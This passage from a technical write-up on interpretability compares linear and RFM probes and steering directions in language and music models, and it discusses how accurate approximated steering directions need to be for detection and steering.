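| Intervals | .618 | .975 | .223 | .083 |
| Scales | .158 | .956 | .176 | .143 |

A linear probe can barely detect scales, while an RFM detects them almost perfectly. Yet steering towards a scale hardly worked, and naming it in the prompt worked slightly better, at .190. Notes, which show the smallest gap between the two probes, were by far the easiest to steer. Perhaps steering a nonlinear attribute requires more than one direction, or a strength that varies with context. But scales also unfold over time, and the probes were trained on synthetic clips, so they may misclassify some of the generated music. Zhao and colleagues leave the lower eigenvectors to future work.

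### How accurate the directions need to be

Approximating the computation matters only if it changes what the probe detects or how the model behaves when steered. Some experiments provide evidence on this by replacing the RFM direction with a completely different one, a far larger change than a reasonable sketch would make.

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* reports that random directions rarely steer successfully at a fixed strength. Their average accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B was about 25%, compared with 73.8% for RFM directions. With a contextual strength, random directions reached 61% to 63%, compared with 83.6% for RFM directions, and were competitive on six of the 11 behaviours. Directions learned by fine-tuning produced similar behaviour to RFM directions on most tasks, although the two were almost perpendicular, with average cosines of 0.05 or less. Successful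 steering is therefore weak evidence that a program has recovered the right subspace.

Side effects may be more revealing. The paper reports models' average accuracy on all 11 tasks when steered towards step-by-step arithmetic with contextual strengths. RFM directions changed accuracy by between +1.3 and −6.6 points, depending on the model, while random directions and single coordinates lowered it by 8 to 14 points. But when the target behaviour was refusing toxic requests, the RFM direction lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy more than random directions did.

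Detection on these tasks can also succeed with a poor direction. A classifier that used only the activation's component along a random direction was right 66% to 68% of the time on average, and 85% to 96% of the time at the best layer. RFM directions averaged 93% to 97%. In most of the datasets, the two classes contain the same questions with different instructions around them, which probably makes the classes easy to separate. Testing whether small errors in a direction matter would require a harder task.

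If an approximation rotates a steering vector by 5 degrees, the vector's component along the intended direction shrinks by only 0.4%. By comparison, a single 0.05 step in the grid search for Llama models changes the steering strength by 10% when the strength is near 0.5. The rotation also adds a component perpendicular to the intended direction, with 9% of the vector's length. The effect of this added component depends on what the perpendicular direction does in the model.

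For detection, the error's direction can matter more than its size. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes four standard deviations apart, the exact concept vector separates the classes with 97.7% accuracy. Turning the vector by 30 degrees towards an unrelated direction with the same spread lowers accuracy to 95.8%, while turning it by only 5 degrees towards an unrelated direction with ten times the spread lowers it to 93.4%. A few directions in the residual stream have far more variance than the rest, so comparing the scores from the exact and approximate vectors on held-out prompts is worthwhile, as well as measuring the angle between them.
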